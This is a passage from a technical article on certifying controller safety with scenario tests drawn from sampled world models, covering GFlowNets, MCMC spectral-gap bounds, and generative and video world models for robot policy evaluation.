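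Here P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes the path, P_B(τ | x) is the probability that a backward policy retraces it from x, and Z is a learned constant. For a given x, the backward probabilities add up to 1, so summing the equation over all paths to x gives R(x)/Z as the probability that the network produces x, as required. Training reduces the squared logarithm of the ratio between the equation's two sides.

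In practice the loss never reaches zero. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar et al., 2026) proves that if the loss is at most c² on every path, the total variation distance from the target is at most 1 − exp(−2c), which is 18% for c = 0.1. The same condition limits the density ratio to exp(2c), which is far more useful for a scenario test. For the same c, the ratio is at most 1.22, so the upper bound on the failure rate from 1,000 scenarios without a failure rises only from 0.69% to 0.84%.

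But nobody can check every path, so Lei and colleagues offer a version of the guarantee that needs only a sample of paths. Half of those paths must start from objects drawn from the true target, and an engineer who had such draws could use them as scenarios instead of using the GFlowNet. Without such draws, Lei and colleagues substitute high-scoring objects found during training, and the guarantee then covers only those objects.

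*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the condition on every path with one on the average training loss. Its bound also depends on the largest ratio of how much of the network's error lies in a region to how often training visited that region. An average loss of 0.0001 and a ratio of 10 would limit the total variation distance to 0.15. If training never visited a region where the network is wrong, the ratio is infinite and the bound does not limit the distance.

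An experiment by Lei and colleagues shows how severe this problem can be. The target distribution was on a four-dimensional grid with 32 positions per side, with almost all its probability in 16 equal clusters, one at each corner. With the standard trajectory-balance loss, the summed absolute error was 1.875 in all five runs. That is a total variation distance of 15/16, the same as for a sampler that produces one cluster and misses the other fifteen. Four other training methods, including their own, had errors between 0.66 and 0.75. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.62, because the test's 100,000 draws are too few to estimate the probabilities of some 65,000 grid points accurately, so these four methods may have been close to correct.

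Some errors persist no matter how long the model trains. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) constructs target distributions that GFlowNets based on common graph neural networks can't represent. It also shows that the number of high-scoring objects found, a popular measure of success, is a poor indicator of whether the learned distribution is right.

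The size of the space is another obstacle for theories. According to *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), the number of training samples that is sufficient grows slightly faster than the number of states, and ten variables allow more than 4 × 10^18 causal graphs. Hu and colleagues note that this analysis uses different losses from those common in practice, and a network that generalises well may need far fewer samples.

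Researchers hoped that GFlowNets would avoid the slow mixing of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a random walk can take very long to move between distant peaks. Draws from a trained GFlowNet are independent, but Brunswic (2026), in *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows*, proves that, with a fixed backward policy, the speed of training near the solution depends on how fast a random walk along that policy mixes. Slow mixing therefore slows training instead of sampling. Brunswic also proves that when construction steps can form a cycle, some widely used losses can approach zero while the sampler remains wrong. Losses based on the difference between incoming and outgoing flow do not have this problem.

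### More data can make a wrong model more confident

An exact posterior would remove all these errors, but it could still be far from the real valley if no parameter setting makes the simulator correct. Hermans and colleagues assume that some setting does, and describe any gap between simulator and reality as a separate problem.

Let K(θ) be the KL divergence from the true process to the model with parameters θ. With n independent observations, the posterior odds of θ₁ against θ₂ grow roughly as exp(n(K(θ₂) − K(θ₁))). The posterior therefore concentrates on the θ with the smallest K, even if that K is well above zero. Delaunoy describes ordinary fitting as having the same target, the parameters whose distribution is closest to the true one.

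Suppose, for example, that the drag on a drone is x² newtons, where x is its speed in units of 10 metres per second. The engineer measures the drag at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a measurement error of standard deviation 0.1, and fits a straight line a + bx with a flat prior. The best-fitting line is x − 1/6. At full speed, x = 1, it predicts a drag of 0.83 newtons, while the true value is 1.

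The controller can supply 0.9 newtons of thrust, so it can't hold full speed in reality. The posterior standard deviation of the predicted drag at full speed is about 0.2/√n. If the posterior is centred on the best line, the share of draws that expose the failure falls quickly as data accumulate.

| Measurements | Posterior standard deviation at full speed | Draws in which the controller fails |
|---|---|---|
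| 10 | 0.063 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 3 in 10^26 |

With ten measurements, a scenario test would almost certainly find the failure. With a thousand, every draw would pass, and the true drag would lie 26 posterior standard deviations from the mean. The draws are independent and come from the exact posterior, so the scenario bound is correct for the engineer's belief. But the engineer's prior rules out curved drag, so every sampled line shares that error.

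Treating the measurement error as unknown hardly helps. The fit would count the curvature as noise and raise the estimated error from 0.1 to about 0.125, which widens the posterior by a quarter. Plotting the measurements against the line would reveal the problem, because the true drag lies above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. This check is impossible at speeds beyond the data, where the gap grows. At 15 metres per second, the line predicts 1.33 newtons, while the true drag is 2.25.

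### Exact draws from a Gaussian process

Gaussian processes are the random functions that describe very wide networks before training. A computer can sample their posteriors exactly if the noise is Gaussian and the covariance function is fixed. The engineer states a belief about the unknown function by choosing the covariance function k(x, x′). A smooth k with a suitable length scale would allow curved drag, and the posterior would approach the true curve within the measured range as data accumulated.

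The formulas for the posterior mean and covariance are the same as for noise-free data, except that k(X, X) + σ²I replaces k(X, X), where σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix.

To draw a function's values at a finite list of inputs, the computer evaluates the mean vector m and covariance matrix C there, finds a matrix L with LLᵀ = C, and returns m + Lz, where z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each new z gives an independent draw. Apart from rounding error, Q equals P, so the scenario bound for the stated belief needs no correction.

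A simulated flight complicates this because each prediction determines the next input, so the inputs aren't known in advance. The computer has to draw the function one value at a time, each conditional on the data and on the values already drawn in that flight. If it ignored the earlier values, the function could have a different value when the drone returned to the same state. Exact computation also becomes slow for large datasets, since the number of steps in the standard method grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Faster approximations exist, but they again raise the question of how far Q is from P.

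Exact sampling doesn't correct a badly chosen kernel k. For example, if k(x, x′) = s² + t²xx′, where s and t are the prior standard deviations of the intercept and slope, every function drawn from the Gaussian process is a straight line.

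## Markov chain Monte Carlo

Most posteriors, unlike that of a Gaussian process, cannot be sampled exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) needs only the posterior density up to an unknown constant. It takes a random walk through the possible world models, and the walk's long-run distribution is the posterior. This avoids the error in a fitted approximation's distribution, but only in the limit, which no real run reaches. Each draw also depends on the one before it, whereas a fitted approximation gives independent draws.

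### How a chain produces scenarios

The basic method is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. From the current world model θ, the computer proposes another model θ′, for example by adding a small random change. It accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, [p(D | θ′) p(θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(D | θ) p(θ) q(θ′ | θ)]),

where q(θ′ | θ) is the density of proposing θ′ from θ. If it rejects the proposal, the next draw is θ again. The intractable p(D) cancels, because it appears in both posterior densities.

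Suppose the chain is as likely to propose a move from θ to θ′ as the reverse, and θ′ has half the posterior density of θ. The chain then accepts the move to θ′ half the time and always accepts the move back. When draws follow the posterior, the chain therefore makes both moves equally often, a property called reversibility. This ensures that if one draw follows the posterior, the next does too. Early draws depend on the starting point, so engineers discard them as burn-in.

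*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) uses such draws as control scenarios. Its method, demonstrated on a vertical farm, is for systems whose internal state cannot be measured directly. For these systems, p(D | θ) has no simple formula because it averages over all possible histories of the hidden state. A particle filter simulates many histories, weights them by their fit to the measurements, and returns an estimate of p(D | θ) that is correct on average. The chain still converges to the exact posterior when the acceptance rule uses this estimate, regardless of how many histories the filter simulates. But one unusually high estimate can make the chain reject proposals for many steps.

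Each draw supplies a model and a present state, and simulated future disturbances complete the scenario. The guarantee assumes that these draws are independent and come from the exact posterior. Lefringhausen and colleagues acknowledge that no burn-in length is rigorously guaranteed to be sufficient and that successive draws are correlated. They recommend thinning, which keeps only every d-th draw, or running a separate chain for each draw.

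### The bound for a clean record

An engineer can still get a bound without assuming independence by using the chain's absolute spectral gap γ. If a quantity has zero average under the posterior, replacing it with its expected value one step later, given the current state, reduces its root-mean-square size to at most 1 − γ times the original. γ is the largest number for which this always holds. Independent draws have γ = 1, and a chain that hardly moves has γ near 0. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) calls 1/γ the relaxation time, so a chain with γ = 0.01 has a relaxation time of 100 steps.

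Let B be the set of models in which the controller fails, and let ε be its posterior probability. If the chain starts in the posterior, the probability that N successive draws all avoid B is at most

(1 − ε)(1 − γε)^(N−1).

*Characterization of cutoff for reversible Markov chains* (2014) proves this for reversible chains with finitely many states. Computer scientists call this inequality the expander hitting set lemma, and *Analyzing Ta-Shma's Code via the Expander Mixing Lemma* (2022) gives another proof.

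To derive the factor 1 − γε, let f be any function that is zero on B and has a mean square of 1, and write it as its mean m plus a remainder with mean zero. Since f is nonzero only on a set of probability 1 − ε, m² is at most 1 − ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. One step of the chain leaves the constant part unchanged and shrinks the remainder to at most 1 − γ times its size. The average product of f and its expected next value is therefore at most m² + (1 − γ)(1 − m²), which is at most 1 − γε. For a reversible chain, this bounds the factor by which each step multiplies the probability of a clean record. The argument also works for continuous parameters.

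No better bound is possible from γ alone. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) describes the "laziest" chain with gap γ. This chain repeats its current draw with probability 1 − γ and otherwise takes a fresh draw from the posterior. After a draw that passes, the next draw fails with probability γε, so the chain attains the bound exactly.

The table shows what the gap does to the bound at 99.9% confidence.

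| Spectral gap γ | ε after 1,000 passing draws | Passing draws needed for ε = 0.69% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.69% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.8% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 1 million |

These figures assume a chain that starts in the posterior. If its distribution after burn-in is within total variation distance δ of the posterior, the probability of a clean record can be at most δ higher. The engineer therefore subtracts δ from β before solving for ε. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Gyori and Paulin, 2014) bounds the distance after k steps by (1 − γ)^k times a measure of how far the starting distribution was from the posterior. Gyori and Paulin discard at least 30/γ steps. For γ = 0.01, discarding 3,000 steps reduces the bound by a factor of more than ten trillion.

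### When some draws fail

Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between an observed failure rate and the true one. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, extend it to chains with a positive gap, whether or not they are reversible. With λ = 1 − γ, the probability that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than t is at most

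exp(−2Nt²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)).

A chain therefore needs (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) times as many draws as independent sampling for the same margin, or 199 times when γ = 0.01. At 99.9% confidence, a thousand draws from the chain give a margin of 83 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for independent draws. A margin of one point takes about 6.9 million draws from the chain, compared with 35,000 independent draws. After a clean record, the hitting bound is better because it gives 60%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 83%.

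Gyori and Paulin use a similar inequality to test whether a probability is above or below a threshold, and they mention verifying stochastic systems as an application. Their sequential tests check the results at intervals and stop once the evidence is strong enough, which saves many draws when the true probability is far from the threshold.

### Thinning, blocks and separate chains

Thinning, which keeps only every d-th draw, discards information but can be worthwhile when the verifier is slower than the sampler. If a reversible chain has gap γ, the thinned chain is also reversible, with gap 1 − (1 − γ)^d. Suppose γ = 0.01 and the chain runs for 100,000 steps. If the verifier checks every draw and finds no failures, ε = 0.69%. If it checks only every hundredth draw and finds none, ε = 1.1%, with 99% less verification.

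Blocking is a more general technique. It applies to processes that need not be reversible, provided that they gradually forget their past. Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, use a mixing coefficient, written b(n) here, which measures how far the distribution n steps ahead, given the history so far, still is from the limiting distribution. If the engineer keeps m draws spaced n steps apart, the probability of any event involving them differs by at most m·b(n) from its value for m independent draws. A clean record then has probability at most

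(1 − ε)^m + m·b(n).

If b(n) = 0.99^n and m = 1,000, a spacing of 1,604 steps reduces the penalty to 0.0001. The bound is then 0.70%, but the run takes 1.6 million steps. For a reversible chain with γ = 0.01, the hitting bound gives the same 0.70% if the engineer keeps every 460th draw, which takes 460,000 steps.

With separate chains, the engineer starts each one independently, runs it for k steps and keeps only the last draw. For any k, these draws are i.i.d. from the chain's distribution after k steps, Q_k, which may differ from the posterior P. The ordinary scenario bound holds for Q_k. To extend it to P, the engineer adds to ε the total variation distance between Q_k and P. This method requires a full burn-in for every scenario.

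### Controllers designed on the draws

If the engineer chooses among finitely many controllers, multiplying the hitting bound by the number of controllers gives a valid guarantee. With γ = 0.01 and 100,000 draws, choosing among 1,000 controllers raises ε from 0.69% to 1.4%.

Controllers with continuously adjustable settings are harder to analyze. Campi and Garatti's proof uses the fact that the supporting scenarios are equally likely to occupy any set of positions in the sample. This step fails for draws from a Markov chain because they are not exchangeable. Lauer notes that earlier scenario theorems, including those for non-convex problems, assume independence.

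Learning theory has bounds that hold for a whole family of models at once. Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, gives some for stationary processes whose dependence fades over time. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) covers chains that repeatedly apply a random contractive function, which brings any two states closer together. These bounds depend on the complexity of the family, and Lauer points out that mixing coefficients are hard to estimate in practice. According to *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, typical bounds also lose a factor of the mixing time, the number of steps needed for approximate independence.

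Tuning a single setting is easier if moving it in one direction can only make the system safer. Lee and Matni study a prediction region whose radius is chosen using the dependent data. A larger region never misses more outcomes than a smaller one, so the guarantee needs only an extra error term, which shrinks as the number of well-separated draws grows.

*Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (2023), an early version of the vertical-farm method, used posterior draws to design the control inputs and certified them with scenario theory. Lefringhausen and colleagues now call that approach conservative and computationally demanding. Their new method chooses the inputs on a training set, with a penalty on the average constraint value in the worst cases. It then counts violations on fresh validation scenarios and computes the exact binomial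 limit. If the inputs don't pass, the method adjusts the penalty and tries again with new validation scenarios, up to a fixed number of attempts that each get an equal share of β.

Only the validation draws have to be independent, so dependence among the training draws may make the controller worse but cannot invalidate the certificate. An engineer who doubts that the validation draws are independent could use the hitting bound if the record is clean, or the Hoeffding bound otherwise.

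### A mode that the chain never enters

All of these bounds require γ or a mixing coefficient, and neither is known for a complicated posterior, so engineers rely on diagnostics computed from the draws.

The effective sample size of a chain of N draws is N/(1 + 2Σρₖ), where ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart. For the slowest chain with γ = 0.01, a thousand draws have an effective sample size of about five. The R-hat statistic compares several chains by dividing the variance of all their pooled draws by the average variance within a chain. A value near 1 means the chains cover the same range, and a large value means they are stuck in different places.

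When every run passes, the pass-or-fail results have no variance, so both statistics are useless for them. The engineer has to compute the statistics for something else, such as the model's parameters.

Suppose the posterior for a valley has two modes: models without downdraughts, with 98% of the probability, and models with downdraughts, with 2%. The controller fails in all the downdraught models. At each step, the chain draws a new model from its current mode with probability 0.9995 and from the whole posterior with probability 0.0005. Its limiting distribution is exactly the posterior, but it moves from a model without downdraughts to one with them with probability 0.0005 × 0.02, or once in 100,000 steps on average.

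A run of 1,000 draws that starts in the calm mode has a 99% chance of never leaving it. Those draws look independent, so the effective sample size is about 1,000. If four chains start there, all four stay with probability 96%, and R-hat is then close to 1. The formula for independent draws then gives the usual 0.69%, although the true value is 2%.

Estimating γ from the output doesn't help. Gyori and Paulin propose estimating it from how fast correlations fade, but for draws confined to the calm mode their estimate would be close to 1, while the true gap is 0.0005. At that value the hitting bound is 99.8%, so the thousand passes provide almost no evidence. Seeing the downdraught mode with 99.9% probability would take about 690,000 steps.

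Better movement within the calm mode would not change this. For a random walk in continuous time, *Markov chain methods for small-set expansion* (2012) proves that the probability of staying in a region for time t is at least exp(−tΦ), where Φ is the region's escape rate. *Relaxation times are stationary hitting times of large sets* (2023) shows that the relaxation time is, up to a constant factor, a measure of how long a chain takes to reach large regions. To know γ, an engineer must therefore already know that the chain does not take too long to reach any large region.

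Widely spread starting points are a better safeguard. If half of the possible starting points lead to the downdraught mode, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four chains starts there, and R-hat would rise if the chains were split between the two modes. But a chain stays in that mode for about 2,000 steps on average, so in short runs the share of downdraught models would reflect the starting points more than the posterior. R-hat also can't detect a mode that none of the chains reaches.

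### Perfect sampling and better proposals

Perfect sampling removes the burn-in error. In coupling from the past, which James Propp and David Wilson introduced in 1996, a computer runs copies of a chain from every possible state, using the same random numbers for all of them. If the copies have merged by a fixed final time, their common state is an exact draw. If not, the computer starts further back and reuses the old random numbers for the later steps. The method is practical when the states have an order that the chain preserves, because the computer then needs to track only the highest and lowest copies, but the weights of a neural network have no such order.

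Other coupling methods run pairs of chains until they meet and use the meeting times to estimate how far a chain is from its limiting distribution. In the valley example, pairs that start in the calm mode would nearly always meet quickly, and only a rare, very long meeting time would indicate the other mode.

If all the modes are known, a good proposal can move the chain between them efficiently. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, place a Gaussian on each mode, with the appropriate weight and curvature, and propose every new model from this mixture regardless of the current one. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the average acceptance rate and the spectral gap approach 1 as the posterior concentrates, so the draws become nearly independent. Their analysis assumes finitely many known modes, but a neural network's modes are hard to find.

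### The long runs of 2021

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) was the most thorough early attempt to sample neural-network posteriors. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior density. The particle can travel far before each accept-or-reject step, so successive draws are less alike than those from a random walk with small steps.

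The computation ran on 512 of Google's specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it used three chains, keeping 240 draws from each after discarding 50. Each draw took about 70,000 steps along the particle's path, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, and for 98% on a film-review classification task. But R-hat was very large for some individual weights, which shows that the chains were sampling different distributions over weights. Izmailov and colleagues argue that predictions matter more than weights, and this is true for a verifier too. But their evidence concerns predictions on ordinary test images, and a controller may fail because of how a world model behaves on other inputs. They also consider a single chain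 extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes.

Suppose these 720 networks were world models and a controller passed in all of them. If the engineer treated them as independent, ε would be 0.42% at 95% confidence. If the engineer counted only the three chains as independent tests, the probability that a new chain of the same length contains a failure would be at most 63%, at the same confidence.

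Izmailov and colleagues also compared these long runs with methods that need less computation. Deep ensembles came closer to the long runs' predictions than standard variational inference did, and about as close as a common approximate MCMC method. None of these methods reproduced the same predictive distribution. The long runs classified ordinary test images more accurately than an ensemble of 50 networks, but they did worse on artificially corrupted images. At high levels of corruption, even a single conventionally trained network did better. So a more accurate posterior does not necessarily give more realistic world models under conditions the data don't cover.

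Some researchers sample from a "cold" posterior, in which the density is raised to a power above 1, because this had improved predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found this unnecessary when the training images were not randomly altered. In a scenario test, a cold posterior also changes the target distribution and can further reduce the probability of small modes, as in mode collapse.

### Neural-network sampling in 2025 and 2026

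Sampling now takes far less computation, partly because newer methods no longer guarantee convergence to the exact target distribution. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) first train a deep ensemble and then start one chain from each network. The chains omit the accept-or-reject test. In a network with many weights, numerical errors add up across the weights, so with the test the sampler would have to take very small steps to avoid frequent rejections.

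Without it, the chain's limiting distribution is no longer exactly the posterior. Sommer and colleagues distinguish this discretisation error from the errors due to the starting point and the finite number of draws. They adjust the step size to keep a measure of the numerical energy error small, so that the other two errors dominate. The method was up to ten times faster than comparable ensembles that used a standard exact sampler, with equal or better predictions. They target an effective sample size of about 10% of the draws, similar to what that sampler achieves.

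This trade is reasonable for predictions because a small bias hardly affects an average. A scenario bound, however, needs a limit on the total variation distance or the density ratio, and a small energy error does not guarantee one. The bias could matter most in the rare models where a controller fails.

The ensemble also determines which regions the chains explore, because the method relies on different starting networks to cover separate modes. Each chain runs 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 of sampling. If the chains stay near their starting networks, the share of chains in each mode reflects how often training ends there, which may differ from the mode's posterior probability. Q is then closer to the seed-induced distribution of a deep ensemble, with some variation around each network.

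According to Sommer and Rügamer, by 2026 sampling from a good starting point took about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. They list successful uses on an image network with 73 million weights and on 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 language model. In the language model, sampling raised the score for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but made predictions of English text slightly worse. They consider the bias from omitting the accept-or-reject step minor, and say that exploring the posterior sufficiently is one of the field's two core problems.

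The number of independently started chains limits what can be certified, just as the number of networks does for a deep ensemble. Each test is more demanding than in an ensemble, because the controller has to pass in every network the chain visits. But the bound still applies to the sampler's distribution rather than the exact posterior.

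## Generative simulators and video world models

Ensembles, approximate posteriors and Markov chains all supply a new world model for each scenario. A generative simulator instead uses a single trained network for all scenarios. The network turns random noise into an environment, such as a day's weather, or into a rollout, which is a simulated run where the system acts and the network predicts what happens next. After training, each new scenario takes only seconds or minutes to compute.

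### From noise to a rollout

An adversarial generator turns a list of random numbers into an output in one pass. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data, and the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. An autoregressive video model produces frames in order, conditioning each on earlier frames and on the system's latest action, and often uses diffusion to make each frame.

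In a closed-loop test, the controller receives a generated frame and chooses an action, and the model generates the next frame. The scenario is the starting frame and all the noise used in the rollout. With fixed weights and settings, these determine how the simulated world would respond to any controller. If every test draws its starting frame and noise independently from the same distribution, the scenarios are i.i.d., and 1,000 rollouts without a failure give the usual upper limit of 0.69% on the failure probability at 99.9% confidence.

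That limit applies to the distribution Q of this one generator. Retraining the generator with another seed would change Q. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) notes that its error estimates for robot tests leave out variation between training seeds.

### How test runs lose independence

Video models usually need a real first frame, and real frames can be scarce. Suppose an engineer has ten of them and runs each with 100 different noise draws. If all 1,000 rollouts pass, the 0.69% limit on the failure rate holds for new noise on the same ten frames. For a new starting frame, the engineer has only ten independent tests, so the limit is 50% at the same confidence.

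A script that resets its random seed can produce exact copies of earlier rollouts. Ten batches of 100 rollouts that use the same frames and seeds amount to only 100 tests, so the limit is 6.7%. Using the same seeds for different controllers is harmless because each controller still faces independent scenarios, and it makes the comparison between controllers more precise.

Filtering generated scenes changes Q. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to move robot scenes into settings such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft, then removed invalid images by hand and kept 746. Suppose 2% of generated scenes are smoky, and a person judging each scene separately rejects 60% of the smoky ones, because smoke looks like an image defect, and 5% of the others. If the scenes were generated independently, those that remain are still i.i.d., but only 0.9% of them are smoky.

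Starting each test where the last one ended makes the tests dependent. If an engineer cuts a ten-minute rollout into 20 tests and a model error makes a cup vanish in the third, the cup may be missing from the 17 that follow. The hitting bound for reversible Markov chains doesn't apply, because simulated events such as a cup falling aren't equally likely in reverse. The blocking bound does apply, but it requires knowing how quickly the simulated world's state becomes nearly independent of its earlier states.

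### How generators lose rare scenarios

Adversarial training only weakly penalises a generator for omitting rare kinds of scenario. The generator's loss is an average over its own outputs, so scenarios it never produces contribute nothing directly. With a perfect discriminator, the original training objective minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. If a generator omits a kind of scenario that makes up 2% of the data but reproduces the rest perfectly, the divergence is only 0.007.

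Diffusion models are less prone to this, because they learn by removing noise from every training example, including the rare ones. But users often change the distribution afterwards with classifier-free guidance. At each step the sampler combines two predictions, one that takes account of the user's description c and one that ignores it. It multiplies the first by γ and the second by 1 − γ, and adds them. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes the description. The intended result is a density proportional to

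p(x | c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ).

Guidance can make a rare hazard either rarer or more common. Suppose an engineer asks for summer days, and downdraughts occur on 2% of summer days and 10% of all days. If summer days are otherwise typical, the formula with γ = 3 cuts the share of sampled days with downdraughts from 2% to 0.07%. If downdraughts occurred on only 0.5% of all days, it would raise the share from 2% to 25%.

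Real samplers do not follow the formula exactly. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which two common sampling methods gave different guided distributions, neither of which was the intended one. They derive the guided distribution for a simplified case and find that it is skewed towards a central output, the one the sampler would produce from zero noise.

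Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on a large image generator, using prompts whose outputs split almost evenly between two modes, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated 512 images at each guidance strength γ. The share of images in the predicted mode grew with γ, although some variety remained at high values. They also note that developers often train faster networks to imitate guided samplers, and that these networks reproduce the skew.

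Truncation also makes outputs more typical, because the user draws the noise from a narrower range than in training. If a downdraught appears only when one noise value is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, its probability is 1 in 740. Halving the standard deviation of the noise reduces that to about 1 in a billion, and discarding all values beyond 2 standard deviations reduces it to zero.

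Researchers measure lost variety with recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator produces. In a test with bird photographs, *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) found that the generator with the most realistic images never exceeded a recall of about 0.49, while another reached 0.59. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) reports scores of 0.66 and 0.67 on a related measure, coverage, for two guidance methods on a large photo collection. These scores depend on the number of images and the measure of resemblance, so a coverage of 0.66 doesn't mean that the generator misses 34% of the real distribution.

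The loss is not inevitable. The method in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) followed the requested label more accurately than two other guidance methods and also had the highest recall of the three, though only on small photographs. The loss can also build up when a generator repeatedly trains on its own guided outputs. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) finds that images of each class then soon become nearly identical, even with modest guidance.

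### Dangerous events are rare in the data

A generator can learn little about events that are rare in its data. *SevDiff* (Laughter, 2026) found that in traffic recordings from an expressway in Nanjing, only 3.5% of interactions between vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, assuming the vehicles kept their current speeds. Laughter trained a small diffusion model on 468 interactions and sampled the rarer ones more often, so that ten levels of severity counted equally in training. The model generated 300 samples for each requested level between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds from a collision, and all of them were within half a second of the requested time.

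This shows good control over severity, but it doesn't show that the generated conflicts are varied. The training set had only 19 interactions at the one-second level, and 300 generated conflicts may differ little from those 19. Also, if an engineer tests all ten levels equally, the resulting bound applies to a mixture with a much higher share of dangerous encounters than real traffic has.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six existing world models on 100 successful and 100 failed robot runs. They inferred the robot's actions from each generated video and compared them with the true actions. All six models had larger errors on the failed runs, and the most accurate model's error rose from 0.445 to 0.712. Tu and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards outcomes that look like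 success, which would hide the failures a safety test needs to find. Their own model, which they trained further on deliberately altered actions, had errors of 0.328 on the successful runs and 0.336 on the failed ones.

### Errors that compound over a rollout

Small errors in each frame can add up to a large error in the whole rollout. Describe each frame coarsely, for example by which objects are where. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the model's distribution for the next frame is within total variation distance δ of the true one. We can then pair generated and real rollouts so that, while they still agree, the next frame also agrees with probability at least 1 − δ. After T frames they agree throughout with probability at least (1 − δ)^T, so the distance between whole rollouts is at most

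1 − (1 − δ)^T.

For δ = 0.001 and a 30-second rollout at 15 frames per second, this is 36%. Adding it to the scenario bound would leave a very weak guarantee, even though each frame is nearly perfect.

Conventional training can make the problem worse, because the model learns to continue real frames but has to continue its own during a rollout. Jeon and colleagues trained models on 15-frame clips of a robot pushing objects, then generated 30 frames. With conventional training, a measure of visible difference from the real video rose from 0.055 within the training length to 0.106 beyond it. With their method, which trains the model partly on its own imperfect predictions, it rose only from 0.053 to 0.077.

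*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a little noise to past frames during training, so that the model learns to tolerate flawed inputs. In 19-second rollouts, the model's average squared pixel error was 0.005, compared with 0.012 to 0.028 for four other models. The other models' failures included robot arms that drifted out of position and objects that moved incorrectly.

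The simulator also runs stably for more than ten minutes, but a stable video can still show the wrong events. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish coherence between frames from consistency of the world they depict. For example, a video of a cup that slides smoothly off a table and hovers is coherent but physically wrong.

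### Testing robot policies in world models

In robotics, a learned controller is usually called a policy. Testing a policy on real robots is slow, so several groups have compared policies' success rates in a world model with their success rates elsewhere.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, introduced a method now known as WorldGym. They trained a video model on recordings from many robots and on data from LIBERO, a hand-written simulator, which also supplied the true success rates. The training data included runs of the policy they tested. They then added random noise to that policy's actions to test the world model on unfamiliar behaviour. They used the language model GPT-4o to judge success from the generated videos.

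| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Original policy, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Original policy, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Original policy, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Moderate noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Strong noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the success rate of the familiar, original policy and overestimated those of the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that it kept the right order within each group, but it did not do so across the groups. The original policy's average over the four kinds of task is 66.5% in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The world model therefore ranked it below the slightly noisy policy, which succeeded 50% of the time in the world model but almost always failed in LIBERO. The 50% figure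 has a standard error of 15 points, so this reversal may be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the 41-point overestimate of the slightly noisy policy's success rate.

Later studies report much closer agreement. Jeon and colleagues tested eight policies that already had scores on RoboArena, a real-robot benchmark. They generated 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each from the first frames of the real trials, and GPT-4o graded each rollout's progress from 0 to 5. The Pearson correlation with the real scores was 0.989, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

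Tu and colleagues compared six policies from the same benchmark on 90 sessions each. The correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.983, and the average error was 2.41 percentage points, or 13 successes across all 540 sessions. Their world model received the first frame and the sequence of actions from each session, so the policies never had to react to generated frames. This removes one way for errors to compound.

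Wang and colleagues tested four policies, at several stages of training, on four tasks with 20 starting arrangements each. Scores in the simulator again correlated strongly with scores in reality, but on three of the tasks the policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator. The starting arrangements came from the simulator's own training distribution, which probably made the two sets of scores agree more closely.

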